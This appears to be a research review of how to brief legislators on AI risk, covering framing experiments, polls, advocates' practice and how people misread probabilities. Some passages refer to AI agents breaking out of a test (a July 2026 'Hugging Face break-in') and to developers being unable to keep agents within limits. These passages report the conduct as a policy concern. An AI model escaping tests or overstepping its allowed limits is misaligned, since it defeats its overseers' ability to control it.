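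A more recent count does not settle the question. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) classifies 684 US federal documents on AI by the risks they cover. It finds no coverage of unfair discrimination in 597 of them (87%) and good coverage in only 37 (5%). A document about buying software for the navy has little reason to discuss discrimination, so low coverage does not necessarily indicate neglect. A single count also cannot show whether coverage was better before 2023.

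The surge of alarm in Congress in autumn 2026 doesn't fit well with the claim that talk of extinction pushes other AI risks out of mind. If anything, electricity bills and chip exports seem to have drawn attention away from extinction by December, though one autumn is weak evidence.

### How both sides could be right

An MP who hears about extinction may worry about fraud as much as before, or slightly more, as Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest. She may still think about fraud less often that month, as people did with climate change during the pandemic. Her committee may also spend more hours on fraud than the year before, because AI as a whole has become a higher priority. Critics of extinction talk could then be right that it draws her attention away from fraud, while their opponents could be right that the committee gives fraud more time.

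The answer may also depend on the timescale. A committee with two aides working on AI can't expand its staff in the week after a warning about extinction, so the time they spend on the warning has to come from other work, and may well come from their work on other AI risks. Over three years, the committee can hire a third aide, and the attention that the extinction warning brought may help fund the position.

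### A test for legislators

A decisive study would need to measure worry, attention and use of time separately. Researchers could offer legislators a briefing on AI and randomly assign those who accept to one of four versions of equal length, covering extinction, present-day harms, both, or an unrelated subject such as flooding. A month later, an interviewer could ask each legislator which issues had been on her mind, without mentioning AI. The legislator would then divide ten hours of an aide's time among 15 subjects. She would rate how much each AI risk worried her only at the end, because the ratings would remind her of risks she had forgotten.

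If people have a fixed amount of worry, legislators who heard about extinction should rate present-day harms lower than those who heard about flooding. If only their attention is limited, the two groups' ratings should be the same, but the extinction group should mention present-day harms less often and spend fewer hours on them. If worry about one AI risk increases worry about others, the extinction group's ratings should be higher. The hours would also show whether any time spent on extinction was taken from other AI risks or from subjects such as transport. The group briefed on present-day harms would test the opposite complaint, that talk of those harms pushes extinction out of mind.

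Researchers could then count speeches and written questions over the following year, but they would need a large sample. Suppose legislators ask an average of two questions a year about present-day harms, with a standard deviation of three. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from two to one, each of the four groups would need about 2 × 2.8² × 3² ÷ 1² ≈ 141 legislators, or 564 in all. That is most of the House of Commons, so researchers would probably have to combine several legislatures.

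Even this design could miss displacement across a whole institution. If MPs who heard about extinction used up the time for AI debates, colleagues who heard about flooding would also lose their chance to discuss fraud. The groups would then look alike, even though extinction had displaced fraud for everyone. Researchers would have to assign whole legislatures to different briefings and compare their hearings to detect this. The American states have 99 legislative chambers, which might be enough to detect a large effect.

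A cheaper alternative is to study an event that affected some legislators more than others. *Climate politics in hard times* (2020) uses a sudden change in the oil price, which made climate policies costlier in some places than in others, to study how MPs responded. For AI, researchers could compare legislators whose local newspapers covered the September 2026 warnings heavily with those whose newspapers mostly covered a flood or a local scandal that week. If talk of extinction pushes other AI risks out of mind, the first group should have asked fewer questions about fraud and bias than the second in the following months.

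## Which ways of framing AI risk have been tested?

Someone briefing an MP for 45 minutes has to choose which AI risk to start with, and whether to present it as a threat to jobs, children or national security. Campaigners, pollsters and academics have tested many of these frames since 2025, mostly on members of the public who answered within minutes. Only one experiment seems to have tested messages about AI on legislators. It took place about a year before ChatGPT was released, and neither of its frames was about extinction.

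### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. Some told a story, such as Robert Williams's mistaken arrest because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails contained only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Three versions presented AI as a matter of economic and geopolitical competition, and three as a social and ethical problem. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

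The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, so the gap is not a good reason to prefer stories. The ethical frame drew as much engagement as the economic one, regardless of party.

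These increases are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 30 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to about 40. The control emails also gave people little to read about AI, so the increases may show only that legislative offices prefer a link about AI to a link about a think tank. The comparison between stories and expert information is fairer because both kinds of email were about AI.

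Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Schiff and Schiff note in their summary of the study that the legislatures with the least access to information may therefore be the hardest to reach.

A click shows that someone noticed the message, but it does not measure recall or support. An aide may click on a fact sheet and never mention it to the legislator. A legislator who opposes regulation may attend the webinar to learn what its supporters are planning. Another may read about Robert Williams and remember him for years without clicking on anything. Zelizer's experiment on veterans' bills came closer to measuring support, because he counted cosponsorships.

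Stories may also help with other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers. However, the researchers picked these policymakers because they already championed the issue, whereas few legislators champion action on loss of control of AI.

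The politics of AI have also changed since 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes 2017 to 2022 as a period when the US parties could cooperate on AI. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and the parties tied AI to subjects they already disagreed about. An ethical frame that appealed equally to both parties in 2021 might not do so now.

### Jobs and children against extinction

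In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against leading with extinction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

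The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. The simplest version of a message's score is the number of times it was picked as most compelling minus the number of times it was picked as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared. With 1,063 participants, each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 700 ÷ 3,500 = 0.2.

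Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored well, and the scores of the three messages on that theme varied least, so the exact wording seems to have mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk ranking last.

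The paper's abstract recommends talking about employment, relationships and mental health, but of these only employment did well in the test. Mental health did badly, partly because of one message about someone whose chatbot therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero. Relationships were not a separate theme in the test. The case for them comes mainly from an earlier survey in five countries, in which 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The abstract also describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

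The four researchers work in communications and advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They advocate campaigning on everyday harms to win public support, then using that support to pass rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. But they take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to make messages about it look unpersuasive. The researchers suggest that people avoid these messages because they don't like to think about their own deaths, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI.

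A bigger weakness is that participants had to predict what would move them. People are not very good at this, as the 1988 research on vivid messages showed. MaxDiff scores are also relative, so the message that came last of 18 might still work better than saying nothing, but the test had no control group to check this. The researchers' own focus groups suggest that the winning theme might also work less well than its score implies, because people cared a lot about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk with politics.

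Other polls also show that jobs are a safe subject and that extinction is a low priority. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Verasight, 78% of respondents agreed with a statement of concern about job losses, the most consistent result across groups. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters around the start of June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, so most of those who expected extinction must have ranked other issues higher.

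As in Coleman and colleagues' surveys, concern about extinction appears much more widespread when people consider it alone. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed with it. The most common objection in Rethink Priorities' follow-up, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more. An advocate can therefore find a poll to support or oppose talking about extinction by choosing between a question about agreement and a question about priorities. Questions about priorities seem closer to the choices a busy legislator makes.

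### Can a catastrophe be made believable?

Some test results favour catastrophic messages. In a pilot that Noah Wilson posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of regulation. However, the pilot had no control group and relied on participants to report how their own views had changed, so some may have given the answer they thought Wilson wanted.

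The most recent test is also the more informative one. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The script started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

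In the first round, the script's reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

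The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with a claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't report the scores, the number of participants or the sponsor, so readers can't tell how large or reliable the improvement was.

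Even so, the result may help reconcile the tests. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction does badly as a framing because it is abstract and far from people's experience. A real break-in by AI agents is neither. But a legislator might be alarmed by the break-in and still doubt that AI could kill everyone.

People may support AI regulation without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. Engagious tested six policies, including a kill switch and compulsory incident reporting. Participants in the first round supported them whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives viewed these specific policies more favourably than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

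### Security, China and corporate responsibility

National security frames seem to appeal to particular groups. In the MaxDiff test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues think international tensions at the time probably raised these scores.

Framing AI risk as competition with China can lead people to opposite conclusions. Conservatives in Engagious' groups worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. This fear could be a reason to oppose regulation, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A briefer who raises China without proposing a policy leaves listeners to choose between racing China and seeking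 a treaty.

Child safety has broader appeal. In the MaxDiff test it did particularly well with women and people over 65, and it was the second most popular theme even among people without children. Many of Engagious' participants also worried about AI's effects on children's education and development. However, these concerns are about chatbots and schools, and an MP who supports age limits for chatbots may still have no view on whether companies can control their most advanced models.

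Some British evidence favours messages that hold somebody responsible. *UK Compass* reports a dial test of five policy messages about AI, which participants rated for persuasiveness from 0 to 100 as they listened. The most successful messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody and had no concrete plan did well at first, but their ratings collapsed when people reflected on them. With only five messages, it is hard to tell whether the best ones succeeded because of their structure or because of something else they had in common. Dial tests can also mislead, because a listener's first reaction may change once she has thought about the message.

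Some message tests are designed to help win elections rather than to inform anyone about AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a report by the polling firm Blue Rose Research for looking for rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies and has its own interest in the debate, but the objection is fair, because a message can win votes for a party without making anyone more concerned about AI. A separate Blue Rose presentation, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans, though AI was rising faster than any other issue.

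### What local officials look for in evidence

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) of Harvard's People Lab studied how policymakers decide whether a proposed measure is worth adopting. In November 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between options whose features varied at random. They did not ask about AI.

The participants were 1,713 people who worked for US cities and counties. Each saw four tables, each comparing two invented programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. The tables listed 15 kinds of information, including a programme's results, its cost, how researchers had evaluated it and whether local politicians supported it. Participants then said which programme they would recommend, if either.

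Researchers can separate the influence of each feature because the features are assigned at random. Programmes with large effects are therefore, on average, no cheaper or more popular than programmes with none. If participants recommend 500 of 1,000 programmes with large effects but only 220 of 1,000 with no effect, the difference of 28 percentage points must come from the size of the effect, apart from some random error.

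The actual difference was also 28 points, by far the largest in the experiment:

| Comparison | Increase in recommendations |
|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | 28 points |
| Favourable rather than unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Lower rather than higher cost | 5.7 points |
| Can use existing processes rather than needing new ones | 5.4 points |
| Sample of 5,000 rather than 20 | 3.2 points |
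| Randomised experiment rather than focus group | 2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

Participants gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. Spohn and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which one good feature makes the others look better. Participants rated the evidence for programmes with large effects as more trustworthy, although its quality was no better on average.

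Participants were also over 10 points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the table gave the result as a percentage change, rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. In the housing scenario, 6% of low-income families faced eviction, and the standard deviation between cities was 3 percentage points. A fall of half a standard deviation was therefore the same result as a fall of 1.5 percentage points or a 25% fall in evictions, though the 25% figure sounds the most impressive.

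The sample was very different from a parliament. Only about 0.7% of the employees the researchers approached took part, 72% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and 2.5% (about 43 people) held elected office. Participants also had the tables in front of them, so they did not have to remember anything.

If the results apply to AI at all, they are a problem for careful advocates, because few AI safety measures have had their effects measured. A company's confident promise that its own safeguards would halve some risk might impress an official more than a rigorous study that found a small improvement. Advocates could still supply information about politics and costs, which researchers often leave out. Spohn and colleagues analysed nearly 16,000 research documents and found that 88% described the evaluation method, but about 30% gave costs and fewer than 12% mentioned the political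 context. These figures are approximate because they used an AI model to classify the documents.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports another conjoint experiment, which had a far larger sample but covered the public. In it, 14,239 adults in seven countries chose between proposals for regulating AI. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was weaker among people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs. Most national politicians belong to that group, so a message about safety may appeal to them less than public polls suggest. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules.

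### When the next visitor disagrees

Almost all these tests measured people's first reaction to one side of the argument. A legislator who hears a warning about AI may hear from an AI company a few days later and not vote for another month. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have studied what happens to framing effects when people hear opposing arguments and time passes. They tested students and members of the public on issues such as urban growth.

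In a 2007 article, Chong and Druckman found that when people heard opposing frames together, their opinions depended more on how strong each frame was than on how often they heard it. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) also varied the timing. Opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together, but when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

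When a policymaker hears two equally persuasive arguments at different times, their order can decide which one seems to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning moves an MP 10 points towards supporting a safety bill, and a company's reply moves her 10 points the other way. If she hears both in one meeting, she ends up where she started. If the reply comes ten days later, when half of the warning's effect has faded, she ends up 5 points less supportive than before. If she had heard the company first and the warning ten days later, with the same fading, she would have ended up 5 points more supportive.

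People who had considered the first message carefully and formed an opinion tended instead to keep that opinion and give the later message less weight. MPs who sit on a technology committee may resemble this group, while those who hear about AI only once and briefly probably resemble the majority. Framing effects do not always fade quickly. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found in 2011 that some effects of a news article lasted two weeks, though their subject was not AI.

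There is a little evidence about competing arguments on AI. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary that should be read with some caution, describes a survey of about 570 people. When arguments for existential risk came with counterarguments, participants lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. Estimates also changed depending on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, which suggests that many did not hold a firm view.

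Estimates rose at the Harvard talk despite the moderator's counterarguments, but the speaker was there to answer them. He would not be there when an MP heard the same objections from a lobbyist days later. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. A lobbyist would probably choose better arguments, or talk about jobs in the legislator's district.

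### Policymakers and the public compared

The main tests differ so much that their results do not form a single ranking of frames.

| Test | Audience | Outcome | Delay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | US state legislative offices | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | Up to a few weeks | Stories and expert information did equally well |
| Spohn and colleagues | US local government employees, few of them elected | Recommendations for invented programmes, not about AI | None | Size of effect mattered most |
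| Trippenbach and colleagues | US public | Predictions of what would prompt action | None | Jobs and children did best, extinction worst |
| Engagious | US focus groups | Reactions while listening, and discussion | None | A real incident made catastrophe more plausible than executives' warnings did |
| *UK Compass* | UK public | Ratings of persuasiveness | Time to reflect | Naming an actor, a consequence and a remedy worked best |
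| Lundgren and Tallberg | Public in seven countries | Choices between regulations | None | Safety beat innovation by 12 points |

Only two pieces of advice are based on evidence from policymakers. One is that a story attracts as much initial interest in AI as expert information does. The other is to describe how much a measure would achieve, what it would cost and who supports it, although this evidence comes from local officials considering evictions and burnout rather than AI. The advice to start with jobs or children, avoid mentioning extinction, use a real incident and name a responsible company is all based on evidence from the public.

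Politicians responded to the wording of the disease problem much as citizens did, so some of the public results may carry over. But a legislator may also care about a message on jobs because it worries her voters, even if it doesn't worry her. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) found that US federal policymakers' attention to AI followed public discussion only when that discussion concerned the economic side of AI. This is reason to expect talk of jobs to reach Congress through voters, but it does not show that a member of Congress in a private meeting would rather hear about jobs than about loss of control.

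## How should a briefing on AI risks be built?

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on a whole briefing about AI risk. Anyone planning a briefing therefore has to combine research on messages and memory with advice from people who regularly brief policymakers. These people have noticed things in meetings that no experiment has covered, but most of them want to persuade their listeners, and they rarely find out what those listeners remember.

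### What experienced briefers advise

ControlAI advises starting with who makes the claim. García Martínez writes that if a visitor says AI could cause extinction, the MP will ask how, and the visitor will have to prove it without being an authority. She prefers to quote the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, hand over the list of signatories and say who Hinton and Bengio are before explaining what worries them. When parliamentarians suspect the company heads on the list of hyping their products, she replies that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

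This order makes sense for a visitor the MP has never met, but the evidence for it is mixed. Executives' warnings did little to convince the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups, though the participants were members of the American public.

She also advises using phrases that a legislator can repeat, because an MP who backs a campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues. One of hers is "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data rather than writing out its behaviour, so they understand little of how it works inside. She avoids jargon such as "jailbreaking". She points out that companies have to show that bridges, medicines and aircraft are safe before the public uses them, but warns that this comparison can shift the conversation to bridges.

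García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and experiments with the rest. She tries new arguments on staff first, because they ask more questions and are more willing to admit that they don't understand. This is a sensible way to find out what confuses people, but she learns only how they react during the meeting.

Her later account, written after more than 140 briefings, adds that a briefer should say early on what the listener can do. An American briefer with the online username Orpheus learned something similar from 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, which Orpheus and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Many staff members asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus had not brought. Orpheus had helped write a paper of more than 20 pages on regulating AI, and began handing out a one-page summary halfway through the trip.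 Few offices had settled views on AI then, so the same approach might be less well received now.

García Martínez recommends following up relentlessly when a parliamentarian has not answered a request for a meeting. Orpheus followed up after the meetings instead, by emailing everyone, and believes that most of the benefit came from the few people who stayed in touch. Only about four staff members both cared a lot about extinction risk and could do much to advance a bill.

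Orpheus also thinks that repeatedly exposing staff to an idea helps, because staff have about 100 other priorities. In a comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a reader objected that advocates for those priorities repeat themselves too, and that offices hire many staff for their skill at seeming to listen. If so, a second email about AI risk may only keep the issue from losing attention to the others.

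### What one signature in three can show

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians, and one in three had publicly backed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. There was no comparison group, and the parliamentarians had agreed to meet her. At first, she had looked for those with an interest in AI.

Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that she wrote to 350 parliamentarians, met 70 of them and got 24 signatures. About one in three of those she met would have signed, but only 7% of those she wrote to. If 10 of the 24 would have signed after reading the statement in an email, the meetings persuaded the other 14, or 20% of those she met.

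A signature is also weak evidence of what the signatory remembers or believes. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. An MP who privately thinks extinction very unlikely might still sign, because that report is accurate and she wants tighter regulation. Her name would also stay on the list if she forgot the argument within a month.

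When ControlAI first showed them the statement, staff and MPs predicted that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had done so, which disproves that prediction even without a comparison group. But dividing 100 supporters by 140 briefings doesn't show that the success rate had doubled, because some supporters may have signed after talking to a colleague, without a briefing from García Martínez.

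### Should a briefer name extinction openly?

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people who think AI is likely to kill everyone should say so plainly to policymakers. He describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start within three years.

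Soares also cites the reception of his book. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, most elected officials declined to comment, and some who praised the book in private would not do so in public, perhaps because they did not want voters to know they agreed.

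The two sides draw opposite lessons from the veto of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm that would have required safety reports from AI companies. Soares had advised its drafters to name extinction explicitly and propose much stronger rules. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, one drafter concluded that a milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He accepts that the veto fits both explanations.

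A critic commented under the essay that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and would have won over none of its opponents. Soares replied that he recalled expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for public debate. So they partly disagreed about what the bill was for. A briefer who needs a vote next week could reasonably choose a different opening from one who wants to change how Parliament talks about AI over five years.

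The opposite approach is to begin with harms the listener already accepts, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend for public campaigns. An MP who worries about jobs will probably listen to the next ten minutes. But the meeting may end before the briefer reaches loss of control, or the MP may remember it as a meeting about jobs.

Some organisations go further and leave the risk out. About ten civil society groups once sent a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole letter. One think tank declined to sign because the letter did not say what the groups were worried about, and sent its own submission.

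*Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re*, an online discussion of how to talk to people in Washington, describes a compromise. The briefer explains the existential stakes in terms the listener can follow, connects the proposals to nearer concerns the listener may have, and listens without trying to convert them. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on legislators, but it separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to confuse: which risk to mention first, and whether to mention extinction at all.

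The framing experiments are relevant to the first choice, though they mostly involved the public. They don't give a briefer who thinks extinction is likely a good reason to leave it out, because the MP would then misunderstand why the briefer had come. Orpheus usually listed loss of control among other threats and would now emphasise it more. A briefer who thinks extinction is very unlikely has no reason to pretend to be alarmed.

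### Does wording matter if most policymakers have never heard the argument?

One person who briefs ministerial advisers and senior civil servants in Europe considers the dispute over candour secondary. He estimates that about 2% of the policymakers he deals with have heard enough about the problem to hold an opinion. Another 10% or so have mainly heard people dismiss it, and about 88% have never had a conversation about it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar guess that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

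Neither figure comes from a survey, and people whose job is to hold such conversations have an incentive to think more are needed. The second estimate also predates the alarm of September 2026, so it may now be too high, at least for Washington.

Even if 88% is right, wording still matters. Suppose an organisation holds 100 meetings a year and convinces 20 people. It could reach 30 by holding 150 meetings, or by finding a message that convinces 30% of listeners instead of 20%. Doing both would convince 45. Finding the better message might take fewer resources than holding 50 more meetings, but nobody has shown that any wording makes that much difference to policymakers. Until someone does, a briefer shouldn't put off meetings to perfect a script.

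A first conversation can also do harm. If the 10% formed their views from the first person they heard, a confusing or exaggerated briefing could add more people to that group.

### How far should a briefer simplify?

In the 2019 essay *You Get About Five Words*, Ray Arnold argues that the more people someone wants to coordinate, the less she can tell them. She can talk to one person for as long as she likes and clear up misunderstandings as they arise. She can ask ten people to read a few books and a thousand to read one blog post, but she can give many thousands only about five words. Arnold warns that these numbers are made up.

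A briefing falls at both ends of this scale. At the essay's rate of 100 words a minute, a visitor who talked for 45 minutes could say 4,500 words, and the MP could interrupt at any point. But she then has to pass the message on to her party, a reporter and perhaps 70,000 voters, none of whom can question the visitor. The visitor can therefore explain the argument properly, provided he also plans what will be left of it after two retellings.

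Arnold (2026), in *You get about.… how many words exactly?*, bases the five-word limit on working memory. For example, people who combine "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" (ML is machine learning) with a point of their own might shorten it to "AI will kill us" or just "AI doom". Daniel Filan, whose objections the post includes, asked why the limit should be five words and not ten, and pointed out that one item in working memory can hold much more than a word. Arnold conceded that this allows more than five words, but thinks listeners can use only ideas they already have a name for.

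Filan's objection seems right, and it is useful for briefers. To most MPs, "drug trial" already means years of testing, a regulator and the possibility of refusal, so "AI needs drug trials" conveys a whole policy in four words. The comparison also carries over assumptions that don't fit AI, such as that a product stays the same after approval.

Arnold's critics also worry that his argument encourages people to campaign with slogans instead of spreading a difficult idea more slowly and carefully. But a briefer cannot stop an MP from shortening a message, though he can choose one that stays true when shortened. "Experts warn that AI could cause extinction" easily becomes "experts say AI will kill us", which turns a possibility into a prediction. "Test dangerous AI before release" might become "test AI first", which loses detail but doesn't mislead.

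### How listeners misread probabilities

Even specialists can mean very different odds by the same words for probability. In 1951 the CIA's analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

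David Budescu and colleagues found a similar problem in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In experiments published in 2009 and 2014, members of the public in many countries took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50%. They came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the words. An adviser could likewise put her intended range beside the word, as in "unlikely (below 10% by 2035)".

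Officials may also use numbers better than briefers expect. In a 2017 study, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals assessments of risky proposals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information than those who read vague phrases. The study did not concern AI or memory.

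The word "risk" doesn't specify a probability. Soares complains that people take it to mean a remote possibility, as if a passenger in a car speeding towards a cliff had brought up "gravity risks". One of his readers warned that people suspect a trick when they are asked to care about a tiny chance because the consequences are enormous. A briefer can avoid both problems by giving an estimate and saying whose it is.

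Expert estimates of AI risk vary so much that a single figure can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median is 5% and the average is 19.6%, which is not close to any of the five estimates. If an MP hears "between 1% and 80%", she may remember only the end that fits what she already believed. It would be more accurate to tell her that four of the five said 10% or less, that one was far more worried, and that nobody knows who is right.

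Handouts for advocates often remove this kind of context. A one-page *cheat sheet* for meetings with members of Congress includes the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe among its "key stats to drop". The line includes no date and no other expert's estimate. A legislator could easily remember it as "the AI companies say 25%". The same sheet describes ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians as "congressional", so details can be lost before a briefing begins.

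### Rebuilding a 45-minute briefing

Suppose an adviser has 45 minutes to brief an MP and plans to cover fraud, biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and extinction. Spending five minutes on each would leave five for questions. The MP would probably come away with a vague sense that AI is dangerous.

The adviser decides that loss of control matters most for this MP, who sits on a technology committee. She spends the first five minutes asking what the MP has already heard. She spends the next five making one claim, "Developers can't guarantee that their most capable AI agents will stay within the limits they set", and supporting it with the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. She then takes ten minutes to explain how training can produce such behaviour.

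She spends the next five minutes on uncertainty. The break-in shows that safeguards failed in one evaluation, but not that AI could kill everyone. To show how unsure specialists are, she says that the middle half of the US security practitioners' estimates of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years ran from 15% to 75%. She puts their much lower estimates for extinction in the handout.

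She then spends five minutes on something the MP can do alone, which is to ask in a written question whether developers must tell the government about such incidents. The last 15 minutes are for the MP's questions.

The adviser leaves one sheet with the MP's aide. It is headed "If another AI system escapes a test", because that is when someone will need it. The sheet gives the claim, the date and source of the incident, the estimates and the wording of the written question to the minister. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask briefers what evidence they rely on and what would change their minds, so the sheet answers both. The other seven risks get a line each on the back. When the minister replies to the written question, the adviser sends the reply to the aide and asks how the MP would explain it to a constituent.

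| Choice | Main support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first, and leaving time for questions | Experience alone | Briefers judge it by how the meeting feels |
| One claim instead of eight | Laboratory evidence on competing memories | The experiments used reviews of invented products |
| A documented incident | Laboratory evidence that people remember stories | Among legislators, stories drew about as much interest as expert information |
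| Uncertainty in words and numbers | Laboratory evidence, and one study of security professionals | Neither measured what people remembered later |
| An action the MP can take alone | Evidence from policymakers, such as the Brazilian mayors | No trial compared an easy action with a hard one |
| A one-page record | Experience alone | The mayors received a printed summary, but nobody tested its effect separately |
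| A follow-up that makes the MP explain the issue | Laboratory evidence on practising recall | The aide may answer for her |

In the rebuilt briefing, the MP hears almost nothing about fraud or bias. A campaign group can accept that omission, but a parliamentary researcher who is supposed to be impartial would be making a political choice by picking one risk. The researcher could send the full list in advance and let the MP choose, or cover one risk per meeting. The design suits a conversation better than a reference document. The Federation's booklet covers many risks and six recommendations in eight pages, which is reasonable for something a reader can consult again.

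### When a memorable message misleads

Every choice that makes the briefing easier to remember could also distort it. An MP who can picture the break-in may think such escapes are common. The adviser cannot correct that impression with a rate, because nobody appears to have published how many comparable tests ended without an escape. But she can say that she chose the incident because it was serious, and that it may not be typical. She should also check the facts beforehand, since a false story can keep influencing people after it has been corrected.

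Lists of famous names can give a false picture of agreement. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI extinction risk, and people who refused to sign don't appear on the list. An adviser who shows an MP the signatories should add that they never agreed on a probability and that other experts consider the danger exaggerated.

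The Federation's booklet avoids this problem by setting its three rival views of AI side by side. But giving the views equal space can also mislead readers, who may assume that a third of experts hold each one.

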